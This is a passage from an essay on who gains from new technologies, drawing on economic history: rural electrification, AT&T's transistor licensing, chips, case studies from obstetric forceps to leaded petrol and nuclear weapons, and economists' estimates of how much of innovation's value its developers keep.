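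Kitchens and Fishback report that engineers at the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) doubled the distance between poles, removed bulky hardware and cut the cost of a line from $2,000 to $850 a mile. The agency charged about 3 percent interest when similar loans usually cost 6 percent. For three farms sharing a mile of line, the lower construction cost and interest rate would have cut the first year's interest from $40 to $8.50 per farm. A private company could have copied the cheaper design but could not have borrowed at the government's rate.

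By 1940, lines financed by the Rural Electrification Administration had reached more than 956,000 farms, more than doubling the number that had electricity in 1935. About 90 percent of the loan money went to cooperatives, and nearly all of them repaid it. Within the next two decades, almost every American farm had power.

Lewis and Severnini estimated the value of rural electricity by comparing rural counties where a large new power plant opened nearby with counties that remained farther from one. Farmland and homes became more valuable in the first group. From these prices they calculated that an average rural household would have paid 24 percent of a year's income for access to electricity, and that the benefits exceeded the cost of the lines even with fewer than four farms to the mile. The companies had therefore passed over many people who would have gained more than it cost to connect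 them. Some of those people would not have kept the gain, because around two fifths of American farmers in 1935 were tenants, and higher land values benefit a tenant's landlord.

### Would the companies have reached the farms anyway?

In *Powering American Farms*, the historian Richard Hirsh argues that the usual story, in which private utilities neglected farms and the government came to the rescue, is badly exaggerated. He finds that the utilities quadrupled the number of farms with electricity between 1923 and 1933, worked out much of what the New Deal agencies later used, and connected more farms than the Rural Electrification Administration did until 1950. A review in the *Indiana Magazine of History* (2023) accepts that the companies did not wholly ignore farms, but criticizes Hirsh for often taking the utilities' promoters at their word.

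The quadrupling began from a very low level, since only 3.2 percent of farms had electricity in 1925. It had also nearly stopped by the time Roosevelt acted. The share of farms with power rose only from about 10 percent in 1930 to 10.9 percent in 1935. The Depression probably explains much of this, and the companies might have resumed connecting farms once farm incomes recovered. Their record after 1935 can't show whether they would have done so on their own, because by then they had competition. Cooperatives complained of "spite lines", which companies ran to the most profitable farms in a district to spoil a cooperative's plans.

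Electricity companies supplied the towns and about a tenth of farms because it was in their own interest. The remaining farmers needed votes in Congress, public credit and a great deal of unpaid organising to get electricity. The government did not have to force the companies to supply them, because it could lend to others who would.

### How outsiders got the transistor

The transistor came from AT&T, which had far more control over its market than any power company had. In the early 1950s, AT&T owned or controlled 98 percent of the facilities for long-distance telephone calls in the United States and 85 percent of those for local calls. Its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment, and its research arm, Bell Labs, invented much of it. Regulators limited the return AT&T could earn on its investments.

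In 1947 John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley of AT&T's Bell Labs built the first working transistor, a device that switches and amplifies electric current. Engineers had used vacuum tubes for both jobs, but the tubes were bulky and often burned out. AT&T shared the invention with many companies, though it could have kept it for its own telephones or licensed it to a few large companies. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) explains that AT&T first showed military researchers and officials how the device worked in September 1951, then invited private companies to a nine-day course in April 1952. Over 100 people from almost 40 companies came, and more than 30 companies bought licences.

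Every transistor licensee got the same terms and paid AT&T $25,000 in advance (about $245,000 in 2021 dollars), which AT&T deducted from later royalties. Masaru Ibuka took a licence in 1953 for Sony, then a struggling young company. By 1957 Sony had released a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units.

AT&T had at least two reasons to license the transistor generously. The government had sued in 1949 to separate it from Western Electric, and its managers did not want to draw attention to the company's power by charging high prices. Some of its engineers, including Jack Morton, also wanted other companies to work on the transistor so that AT&T could learn from them. The company used huge amounts of electrical equipment, so it stood to gain from better transistors whoever invented them, much as the Cornish mine owners gained from one another's engines. AT&T had also licensed other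 patents before the lawsuit was settled, at royalties of 1 to 6 percent of sales. The lawsuit may therefore have affected how openly and on what terms AT&T licensed the transistor more than whether it did so.

Nagler and colleagues measured the effect by counting later patents that cited Bell's transistor patents. They compared these counts with those for other companies' patents from the same year and technical class that had received the same number of citations before 1952. After the course, citations of the transistor patents rose by about 135 percent relative to the comparison group, and the increase extended well beyond the technical fields of the original patents. Citations did not rise further when the royalty later fell to zero, which suggests that access had mattered more than price.

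The comparison is difficult because few inventions resemble the transistor. One of the other patents in the group was for a fuel injection spark plug. Nagler and colleagues checked their result by comparing citations from different fields to the same patent, and got a similar answer. They can't separate the effect of the training from that of the licence, or tell whether the later inventions would have arrived anyway after a few more years.

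### The antitrust decree of 1956

The lawsuit ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T had to license 7,820 existing patents without royalties and future ones at reasonable rates. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications, but it kept Western Electric.

AT&T did much to shape this outcome. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied hard against breaking up AT&T. The attorney general asked the company to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and in 1954 it offered to license its patents for reasonable royalties. Early that year, when a settlement came into view, its shares gained about 11 percent relative to those of other large companies. AT&T still tried to limit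 what it gave away. From 1955 its pending patents took unusually long to be issued, so some came out after the cutoff date and AT&T could charge royalties on them.

To measure the decree's effect on later invention, Watzinger and colleagues matched 4,533 Bell patents published before 1949 with about 70,000 patents from other companies. Each match had the same publication year, technical class and number of earlier citations. From 1949 to 1954, other companies cited the two groups at nearly the same rate. From 1955, by which time people in the industry could expect free licences, other companies cited the Bell patents more often.

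Watzinger and colleagues estimate that without the decree, a Bell patent would have received about 0.115 citations a year from other companies. It actually received about 0.135, or 17 percent more. Across all 7,820 patents, that is about 940 additional citations in six years. They value the inventions behind these citations at up to $5.7 billion, but that assumes nobody would have made any of them without free access to Bell's patents.

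Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70 percent of the increase in citations to AT&T's patents. Their citations rose by 32 percent, while those of larger and older companies rose by 6 percent. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already exchanged patents with AT&T and were exempt from the decree, did not cite AT&T's patents any more than before. Citations from these three companies should also have risen if the cause were simply growing interest in Bell's fields.

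Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications, although the government had set out to open that market. AT&T's local telephone companies continued to buy from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival could use the patents for free but had hardly anyone to sell to. Watzinger and colleagues again find a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications in the version of the study published in 2020. The telecommunications market opened much later, after a second lawsuit led to AT&T's break-up in 1984.

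The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than the evidence on citations. In the 2017 version, patenting grew by about 25 percent more in narrow technical fields that contained a free Bell patent than in similar fields without one. But the gap began to widen in 1953, before AT&T had proposed any terms, so something else must have contributed. The transistor licences of 1952 are an obvious candidate.

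Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later called the 1949 lawsuit one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry. The citation results support him, though the pressure worked where AT&T had little to lose. The company did not sell cars or measuring instruments, and the decree barred it from entering those markets. Power companies also gave up farm customers that most of them had not wanted. We can learn little from either case about what happens when the owners of a technology want to compete in most of the markets that use it.

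### Missiles, spacecraft and the price of a chip

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts several transistors and other components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor invented it independently in 1958 and 1959. Kilby had attended AT&T's transistor course while working for another company. Few commercial customers would pay the high price of the first chips, but the US government bought them, mainly for the guidance computers of the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft, which had to be light and reliable.

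The economist John Tilton published figures in 1971 that show how quickly this changed.

| Year | Average price of an integrated circuit | Share of US production for military and space use |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1964 | $18.50 | 85% |
| 1966 | $5.05 | 53% |
| 1968 | $2.33 | 37% |

Government orders let manufacturers produce in volume, and with practice they made fewer faulty chips. But the government did not make them pursue civilian customers. In the mid-1960s Noyce cut Fairchild's prices below the cost of production because he expected larger sales to bring costs down. Competition among licensed manufacturers gave each of them a reason to keep cutting prices.

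The U.S. military bought chips to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union, which is a clear case of a narrow motive. Within ten years, civilians were buying most of the output. The state acted as a customer, and much of the further spread came from companies seeking a larger market.

### Solvents in the groundwater

Chipmakers clean silicon with strong solvents, and in the early decades many of them stored the waste in underground tanks. In 1981 Fairchild discovered that a tank at its factory in San José, California, had leaked into groundwater that supplied a public well. Parents nearby had noticed miscarriages and birth defects, and state health officials confirmed that there were more than expected. Later studies did not find that the leak explained the excess. Santa Clara County, the centre of Silicon Valley, has 23 sites on the federal priority list for cleanup, more than any other US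 county, and electronics companies were responsible for most of them.

The companies had buried the tanks partly to reduce the risk of fire, and many of them may not have known about the leaks. But they knew the solvents were toxic, and they seldom monitored the soil around the tanks until local and state governments required it in the 1980s. This fits the claim that developers neglect harm to outsiders, although it looks more like carelessness than a decision to sacrifice the neighbours. People who lived near the factories drank the water, while buyers all over the world benefited from cheaper chips.

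The price of electricity did not reflect how unevenly its benefits and harms were spread, because plant owners paid for coal but not for the harm its smoke caused. A 30-megawatt coal plant, small by later standards, burned more than 500 tons of coal a day. Lewis and Severnini, with Karen Clay, studied mid-twentieth-century plants like these and found that their effect on infant deaths depended on how many homes already had electricity. In counties where few did, more coal power went with fewer infant deaths, probably because families could pump clean water and stop burning fuel indoors. In counties where nearly all did, infant deaths rose with more coal power.

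### Ding's case for diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries, too, overestimate the value of keeping an invention to themselves. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), he describes the traditional theory that a country becomes an economic power by pioneering a new industry and dominating the market. Ding gives more weight to how widely a country's other industries adopt a general-purpose technology, a process that takes decades and requires many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

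Ding's main example is machine tools, the equipment that cuts and shapes metal parts. Between 1870 and 1914, Britain, France and Germany were stronger in science than the United States and built very sophisticated machine tools, but American companies used such tools in more industries, to make standardised parts that fitted any copy of a product. Ding attributes this wider use to training. Britain produced too few mechanical engineers, while Germany produced many but taught them theory and left them poorly connected to industry. The United States went from fewer than 20 universities to more than a hundred within a few decades, and many of them trained engineers. A law that funded colleges to teach practical subjects helped this expansion.

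This is a good argument against hoarding an invention, but one country's rise has many possible causes. The United States also had a huge domestic market, cheap raw materials and millions of immigrants, and its high wages gave employers a reason to mechanise. The theory is also about a country's total output, not how its people share it. A country could adopt machine tools in every industry while factory owners kept most of the gains. And diffusion within a country doesn't mean that its government wants other countries to catch up.

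Ding applied the theory to AI in January 2022, nearly a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and suggested the effect on national productivity might take four decades to appear. That estimate assumes AI spreads like earlier technologies, but it may spread faster because people can start using a chatbot without rebuilding a factory. The advice to train people and help smaller companies adopt AI applies however long the effect takes.

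### Chips that very few companies can make

Ding's theory works less well when a country cannot get the technology at all. Billions of people use semiconductors, but as their use has spread, control over the most advanced ones has become more concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. It depends on machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Frey (2025) reports in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that Nvidia, which designs chips but does not manufacture them, supplies about 92 percent of the specialised processors used to train AI models.

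Each generation of chips required more expensive factories and equipment, and most manufacturers dropped out. No company planned the whole arrangement, but governments can use it to hold other countries back. Under pressure from the United States, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, which is one reason China has less computing capacity for AI.

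Frey credits American antitrust action against AT&T and IBM with opening markets to newcomers in the computer era, and wants governments to protect competition in AI as well. Free patents would help newcomers to chipmaking much less today than they did in the 1950s. In 1952 a company could enter the business with a $25,000 licence, nine days of training and some capable engineers. An advanced chip factory now costs around $20 billion, and its owner depends on ASML for lithography machines.

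## Technologies that were shared, kept secret or made safe only late

Steam engines, electricity and semiconductors all eventually spread widely. Six other technologies vary more in why people developed them and in their outcomes: the obstetric forceps, the three-point seat belt, the World Wide Web, the human genome sequence, leaded petrol and nuclear weapons.

### The Chamberlens' forceps

The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons and physicians in seventeenth-century London, could often deliver a baby alive when its head was stuck. They used forceps with two curved blades that fitted around the head, while other practitioners commonly used hooks, which killed the child. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe how the family hid the forceps in bags and under surgical drapes for more than three generations. Their paper, *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, contrasts the forceps with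 the seat belt to introduce its argument that everyone has a moral claim to benefit from advanced technology.

The family was willing to sell the secret. Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris in 1670 to sell it, but he ruptured the uterus of the woman he tried to deliver and she died, as Phillips recounts in *Men-Midwives of the past*. Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery* describes a petition in which Hugh's father, Peter, lamented the deaths that ignorant midwives caused and hinted that he would reveal his method if the House of Commons paid him. The family tried and failed to get a patent in the 1680s, according to *The Engines of Our Ingenuity*. Historians at the Science Museum Group think Hugh sold the secret to a Dutch obstetrician, Hendrik van Roonhuysen, in 1692.

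Forceps became public in Britain in 1733, according to *Recovering the clinical history of the vectis* (Jenkins, 2019). The Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn had demonstrated a similar device ten years earlier. The family's other instrument, a single-bladed lever called the vectis, stayed secret until 1783.

The number of deaths caused by the secrecy is hard to estimate. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh write that forceps became standard within a decade of Palfijn's demonstration, but the Science Museum Group's *Chamberlen-type obstetrical forceps* describes a slower spread. In the late eighteenth century the leading English man-midwife, Thomas Denman, taught colleagues to wait until the baby's head had rested low in the pelvis for six hours before using forceps. *The Forceps*, a note from 1869, reports that doctors at a Dublin hospital used them in 232 of 6,053 births, or about one in 26. At that rate,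 England around 1700, with roughly 150,000 births a year, would have had nearly 5,800 forceps deliveries a year. Some of them would have saved a life, and others would have failed, as the one in Paris did.

Publication also didn't guarantee that an instrument would spread. Denman came to admire the vectis, but using it took a subtle skill that students learned best as individual apprentices. Jenkins argues that the vectis disappeared because nineteenth-century medical schools moved to large classes, and forceps were easier to teach by rule.

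### The seat belt that Volvo gave away

Much of the early work on the Volvo seat belt took place outside Volvo, a popular example of a company that put lives before profit. In the early 1950s, road accidents were injuring more and more employees of Vattenfall, Sweden's state power company. Vattenfall asked its car suppliers for belts, but by its account they showed little interest because they thought belts would make motorists worry that driving was dangerous. Two Vattenfall engineers then designed a diagonal belt and tested it by using a crane to drop cars with dummies inside. Vattenfall started fitting belts in its vehicles in 1956. It makes sense that Vattenfall acted first, since its own employees were getting hurt, while carmakers stood to lose sales by mentioning the danger.

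A surgeon who advised Vattenfall knew Volvo's new head, Gunnar Engellau, and pressed him to install seat belts. Volvo's engineer Nils Bohlin, who had worked on ejection seats, combined a diagonal strap with a lap belt and anchored both low beside the seat. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* explains that Swedish patent officials were unsure whether the design was new enough, because another three-point belt already existed. Volvo got its patent and let every other manufacturer use the design for free. Volvo Cars' *Volvo's three-point safety belt turns 50* describes the patent as open from the start, whereas Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* places the decision around 1963. Volvo may have given up less than it seems, since a patent so close to earlier designs might have been hard to enforce.

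In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane estimates that seat belts saved 329,715 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Kahane, who worked for the US road safety agency, started from recorded deaths. If belts halve the risk of dying in a certain kind of crash, 100 deaths among people who wore them imply that another 100 people survived because of their belts. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite this work for the number of lives saved by the modern design, but the total also includes older lap belts and automatic belts. It compares belts with no belts, so we can't use it to work out how many people would have died if Volvo had charged for its patent.

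The timing suggests that the price of a licence was not the main obstacle. In 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the belt, all vehicle safety improvements saved only 816 American lives. Between 1984 and 1988, as states were making drivers wear belts, the annual number rose from 4,835 to about 11,300. The German patent office's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted* describes a similar delay. German law required belts in new cars from 1974 and made people wear them from 1976, but only about 60 percent did. After the government introduced a fine of 40 marks in August 1984, more than 90 percent did.

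Volvo helped bring about such laws. In 1967 it presented a study of 28,000 accidents in Sweden, which found that belts reduced injuries by about half. According to Lemelson-MIT, the study helped persuade American regulators to require three-point belts in front seats.

### CERN and the World Wide Web

Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, so CERN owned the rights. Robert Cailliau, the first person to join the project, recalls in *Twenty years of a free and open www* that in 1992 he and Berners-Lee considered charging a royalty for every installation, or buying the rights from CERN and starting a company. Cailliau was inclined to start the company, but they had only some standards and a few plain pieces of software, nothing they could patent, and they would have had to compete with established networks. They eventually decided that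 they cared more about making something useful than about getting rich.

Cailliau spent about six months working out the details with CERN's lawyers. On 30 April 1993, CERN gave up all its rights to the software and allowed anyone to use, change and distribute it. CERN Courier's *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (2019) traces the decision to CERN's founding Convention, which required it to publish its results or make them generally available. Scientific American's *The World Wide Web Became Free 20 Years Ago Today* gives another reason: other groups, chiefly the Illinois laboratory that made the Mosaic browser, were trying to turn the Web into their own commercial product.

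Gopher, a rival system from the University of Minnesota, offers a rough comparison. It let people find documents on the internet through text menus, and in early 1993 it was far more popular than the Web. That year the university announced that businesses would have to pay hundreds or thousands of dollars for a licence. Users who had contributed code for free felt betrayed. Bob Alberti, one of the programmers, later said that the fee "socially killed Gopher", according to MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016).

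Cailliau writes that Gopher stagnated after Minnesota announced its fee and that this discouraged CERN from charging. But if the legal work took six months, he and Berners-Lee had made their choice by about October 1992, before the announcement. Gopher also kept growing at first, and its traffic rose about elevenfold in 1993. The Web's traffic grew more than 3,400-fold that year, though from almost nothing. The Web also gained pictures and a popular browser in 1993, and modems became twice as fast in 1994. *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?* points out that the early, text-only Web was not obviously better than Gopher, so the fee may have mattered, but nobody can separate its effect from that of these other changes.

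CERN soon realised that anyone could turn its public-domain software into a private product and stop others from using it. For the next version, in November 1994, it therefore kept the copyright and granted everyone a permanent free licence, as CERN's *Licensing the Web* explains. CERN's decision determined who could use the Web but had much less influence over who later dominated it. Neither approach stopped companies such as Google and Amazon from becoming extremely powerful with the help of the free standards.

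### The race to sequence the human genome

The public Human Genome Project started in 1990 and planned to finish by 2005. From 1996, its laboratories had to put each new sequence online within 24 hours. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter formed Celera, a company that intended to sequence the whole genome in three years and sell the data. The public project then brought its deadline forward to 2003. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, and by 2003 the public project had sequenced everything in Celera's draft.

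For up to two years, Celera alone had the sequences of 1,682 genes, about 6 percent of the total. It controlled them mainly through contracts. Academics could use the data without charge if they agreed not to redistribute or commercialise it. Drug companies knew that all of the data would soon be free, but they paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access because they didn't want to wait. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence.

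Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this episode to measure how private control affected later research. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or another trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Companies and hospitals used 3 percent of the Celera genes in diagnostic tests, compared with 5.4 percent of the others. Part of the gap arose because some public laboratories had chosen to start with genes of known medical value. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, Celera's control still appeared to reduce later research and testing by 20 to 30 percent.

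Williams also compared each gene with itself before and after it became free, so that differences in medical promise between genes could not explain the result. Publications increased in the first year of free access and stayed higher. A third comparison used only Celera genes, of which the public project sequenced 1,047 in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which genes came first. Scientists soon published at similar rates on both groups, but they continued to know less about the genes that became free in 2003. The results are consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research for each extra year of control.

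Celera may still have done more good than harm. Many observers think competition from Celera sped up the public project. If so, even the genes Celera controlled longest became free about two years before the project's original deadline. Williams suggests that a lump-sum payment to Celera might have been better than letting it restrict the data. The Chamberlens had wanted a similar bargain from Parliament. The harm may also depend on the terms of ownership. In later work, Williams and Bhaven Sampat found that patents on human genes had, on average, no important effect on follow-up research.

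### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead prevented "knock", the badly timed burning of fuel that wastes power and can damage an engine. Ethanol also prevented knock, but much more of it was needed, and General Motors could patent the use of lead but not ethanol. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923.

Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1922 the US Surgeon General asked about the danger of leaded petrol to the public, and Midgley replied that the company had considered the matter seriously but had no experimental data. By early 1923 Midgley had lead poisoning himself. In October 1924 five workers died and dozens became ill at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the lead additive. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and its makers suspended sales in 1925.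 A committee of experts studied the question for seven months and found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might prove harmful and recommended further research at public expense.

The government left that research to the industry. For about four decades the leading American authority was Robert Kehoe, medical adviser to the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive. Ethyl, General Motors and the chemical company DuPont paid for his laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe maintained that the body could cope with small amounts of lead and that it was up to critics to prove otherwise. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had measured lead while working out the age of the Earth, estimated that Americans had about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies.

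The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol from 1973. By then, carmakers also needed unleaded petrol, because lead ruined the catalytic converters they were about to install. But the US did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 percent. In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that childhood exposure had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 per person. They calculated this from blood tests and studies of how lead affects children's IQ scores, so the total is less certain than it looks. Still, for decades drivers got more efficient engines while lead harmed the health of children who had never bought petrol.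 The deaths at the plant had interrupted sales within months, but regulators took half a century to act on the slower harm to the public, which was much harder to see.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States developed the atomic bomb to get ahead of another state, and very few people made the decision. In October 1941 President Roosevelt restricted discussion of atomic policy to six people, including himself. Congress provided about $2 billion, but almost none of its members knew what the money was for. Harry Truman received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945.

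The Manhattan Project's original aim was to build the bomb before Germany did. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason. In August 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year. Its monopoly ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb it had built with some help from spies. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, though the cost has kept the technology away from companies and most states.

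Governments then tested their weapons in the open air. In March 1954 an American bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with more than twice the expected force. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September. Researchers at the US National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from tests in Nevada would cause about 49,000 cases of thyroid cancer among Americans, though the number could be anywhere from 11,000 to 212,000. Children who drank contaminated milk faced the greatest risk. After Kodak threatened to sue, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, warned the company in advance so that it could protect its film, but the commission did not warn the children's parents.

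Public alarm about fallout from nuclear tests grew in the 1950s. Scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected baby teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive substance from the tests. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout decreased sharply, although France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty is only weak evidence against Vinge's view that rivals can't refrain from pursuing an advantage, since the signatories could still test underground and the world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads by 1986.

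### Does motive predict who gained?

| Technology | Main motive | Who gained | What changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forceps | Income for one family | The family and its patients, then the wider public | Other people learned or reinvented the design |
| Seat belt | Safety of employees, then of Volvo's customers | Car users in many countries | Free licence, then laws that made people wear belts |
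| World Wide Web | Useful research tools | Users everywhere, and companies that built on it | Release without royalties |
| Human genome | Public science at one project, profit at Celera | Researchers and patients, with a delay for some genes | A public rival produced the same data |
| Leaded petrol | Profit | Its makers and drivers, while the public bore the harm | Independent research, regulation and new car technology |
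| Nuclear weapons | Advantage over other states | Disputed, because deterrence may also have prevented wars | Rival states, public protest and a treaty on tests |

The Chamberlens, Celera and the makers of leaded petrol all wanted money, but the results were very different. Who gained depended more on whether someone else could supply the same thing than on the desire for profit. A skilled metalworker could have copied the forceps cheaply, but only after seeing them. Celera could restrict its data only until the public project caught up. Volvo could not have kept its belt secret, because anyone who got into the car could see how it worked.

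Cheap copying doesn't protect outsiders from harm, and it can spread a harmful product faster. The cases of lead and fallout suggest that protection depends more on whether people can see the damage and force the developers to respond. Motive still had some influence. Volvo published a large study of seat belts, and it stood to gain from proof that they worked. Ethyl, which would lose from proof that lead was harmful, funded the research of a man who doubted the harm.

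Celera's data eventually reached everyone, much as British textile machines reached Asia, but six cases can't show how often a selfish motive leads to a broad benefit. Motive, secrecy, the cost of copying, the visibility of harm and outside pressure all varied at once, so there are almost as many possible explanations as cases. Six other technologies might favour a different explanation. The selection also includes only technologies that became known. Historians can study the Chamberlens' secret because the forceps eventually became public and someone found the family's instruments under a floor in Essex in 1813, but they can't count the inventions that disappeared with their owners.

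## How much of an innovation's value its makers keep

Economists have tried to measure how much of the benefit from innovation across a whole economy goes to people other than the innovations' owners, which avoids relying on hand-picked cases. Most of their figures cover the United States since the Second World War.

### Nordhaus's 2.2 percent

In 2004 the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of innovations went to the innovators in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. His method compares productivity growth with profits. If a new machine cuts the cost of making a chair from $100 to $90 and the manufacturer can still charge the old price, its profit rises by $10 a chair. If competitors get similar machines, the price falls towards $90 and the gain goes to buyers. So if innovators kept most of the value they created, profits would rise strongly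 when productivity did, but Nordhaus found only a weak link between the two.

*Who Gains from Innovation?*, an NBER summary, reports that innovators at first keep about 7 percent of an innovation's value. Rivals then copy or overtake them, and the extra profit shrinks by about 20 percent a year. Over the innovation's life, its developers keep about 2.2 percent of the value.

An innovation worth $100 billion to society would therefore leave its developers about $2.2 billion. The fall from 7 percent to 2.2 is easiest to see with a formula:

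captured share = a · r / (r + d)

where a is the share that developers keep at first, d the rate at which their extra profit shrinks, and r the discount rate, which measures how much less a gain is worth for each year of waiting. A discount rate of 9 percent reproduces Nordhaus's result. At that rate, an innovation that saves society $9 billion a year forever is worth $100 billion today. Its developers receive $630 million in the first year and a fifth less in each year after that, which is worth about $2.2 billion in all.

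Nordhaus used the estimate to explain the stock-market boom of the late 1990s. If computer and internet companies could have kept 90 percent of the value they were creating, their shares might reasonably have gained about $6 trillion, close to their actual gain between 1995 and 2000. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) extended the estimate to major industries and again found that consumers received most of the benefit. The title refers to an alchemist who learns to make gold and forgets that its price will fall once others can make it.

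The 2.2 percent figure probably understates what a successful inventor gets. Nordhaus compared profits with the value of all productivity growth, including improvements from public research or workers' experience that no company could have charged for. Profits also exclude the salaries of the people who developed the technology. By comparison, Boulton and Watt's fees on an engine from 1790 would have come to about 11 percent of its fuel savings.

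### What research is worth to everyone else

Other economists start from research spending instead of profits. One company's research may help other companies, which can learn from it, or hurt them by drawing away their customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated these effects by measuring which American companies patented in the same technical fields and which sold in the same industries. A maker of car batteries and a maker of phone batteries, for example, can learn from each other without competing for customers. Research and output might also rise together because an industry is doing well, so Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax breaks, which made research cheaper for some companies than for others.

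They estimated a private return of 21 percent and a social return of 55 percent. An additional dollar of accumulated research raised the annual output of the company that paid for it by 21 cents, and that of all companies together by 55 cents. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the analysis with nearly 2,000 companies and data up to 2015. The social return was about the same, at 57.7 percent, but the private return had fallen to 13.6 percent.

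In their equations, only about 3.5 of the 57.7 cents are new output at the company that did the research, and the other 54 are new output at companies that use similar technology. The company still gains 13.6 cents, because it takes about 10 cents of business from its competitors. If that is right, nearly three quarters of what a company gains from research comes at its rivals' expense, and society benefits mainly because other companies use the knowledge. This fits the motive reading of the narrow-interest claim rather well but counts against the gain reading. The 10 cents is a rough figure, since Lucking and colleagues assumed that half of a rival's loss in market value came from lost output.

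Lucking and colleagues put the private return at about a quarter of the social return, far above Nordhaus's 2.2 percent, because they left out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. Their private return also has to cover the cost of the research, while Nordhaus counted only profit above an ordinary return on investment.

In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2020) estimated the benefits of research without tracing them from company to company. They imagined that the United States stopped all research for one year and then resumed where it had left off. The country would save a year's research spending, about 2.7 percent of national income. But it would reach every later level of productivity a year late, so its income would always be about 1.8 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that permanent loss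 is worth 36 percent of one year's income. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a benefit of $13.30 for each dollar of research, including money spent on failed projects.

This calculation credits research with all growth in income per person, so Jones and Summers tested less generous assumptions. If the benefits took 20 years to arrive, a dollar of research would still return $4.90. If the cost included all the extra equipment and buildings workers needed to use new ideas, it would return $4. Their cautious estimate was about $5, or $10 to $20 after allowing for longer lives or for official statistics that overstate inflation.

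More recent work looks at government-funded research. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) found high returns to American public research outside defence, which ITIF's *CHIPS Act Could Boost US Productivity* (2025) puts at 140 to 210 percent. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) then traced how unexpected changes in American research budgets affected 69 other economies. It estimates very roughly that the world gains twice as much as the United States does, so the United States keeps about half the benefit. Most of the foreign benefit went to countries outside the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, and defence research contributed little of it. De Souza and colleagues think open scientific publication was one of the main channels, so the result may not apply to technology that its owners keep secret.

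None of these returns depends on how the gains are divided among people. If one person had received all the growth in American incomes, Jones and Summers would still have calculated a benefit of $13.30. The 54 cents in the study by Lucking and colleagues goes first to other companies, whose shareholders might keep much of it.

### A small share can make a few people very rich

Suppose ten founders and investors own a company whose innovation is worth $100 billion, and they keep $2.2 billion of that, or $220 million each. The other $97.8 billion, divided equally among about 340 million Americans, comes to less than $290 each. Although the public receives nearly all the value, the ten owners become rich enough to finance political campaigns or buy newspapers.

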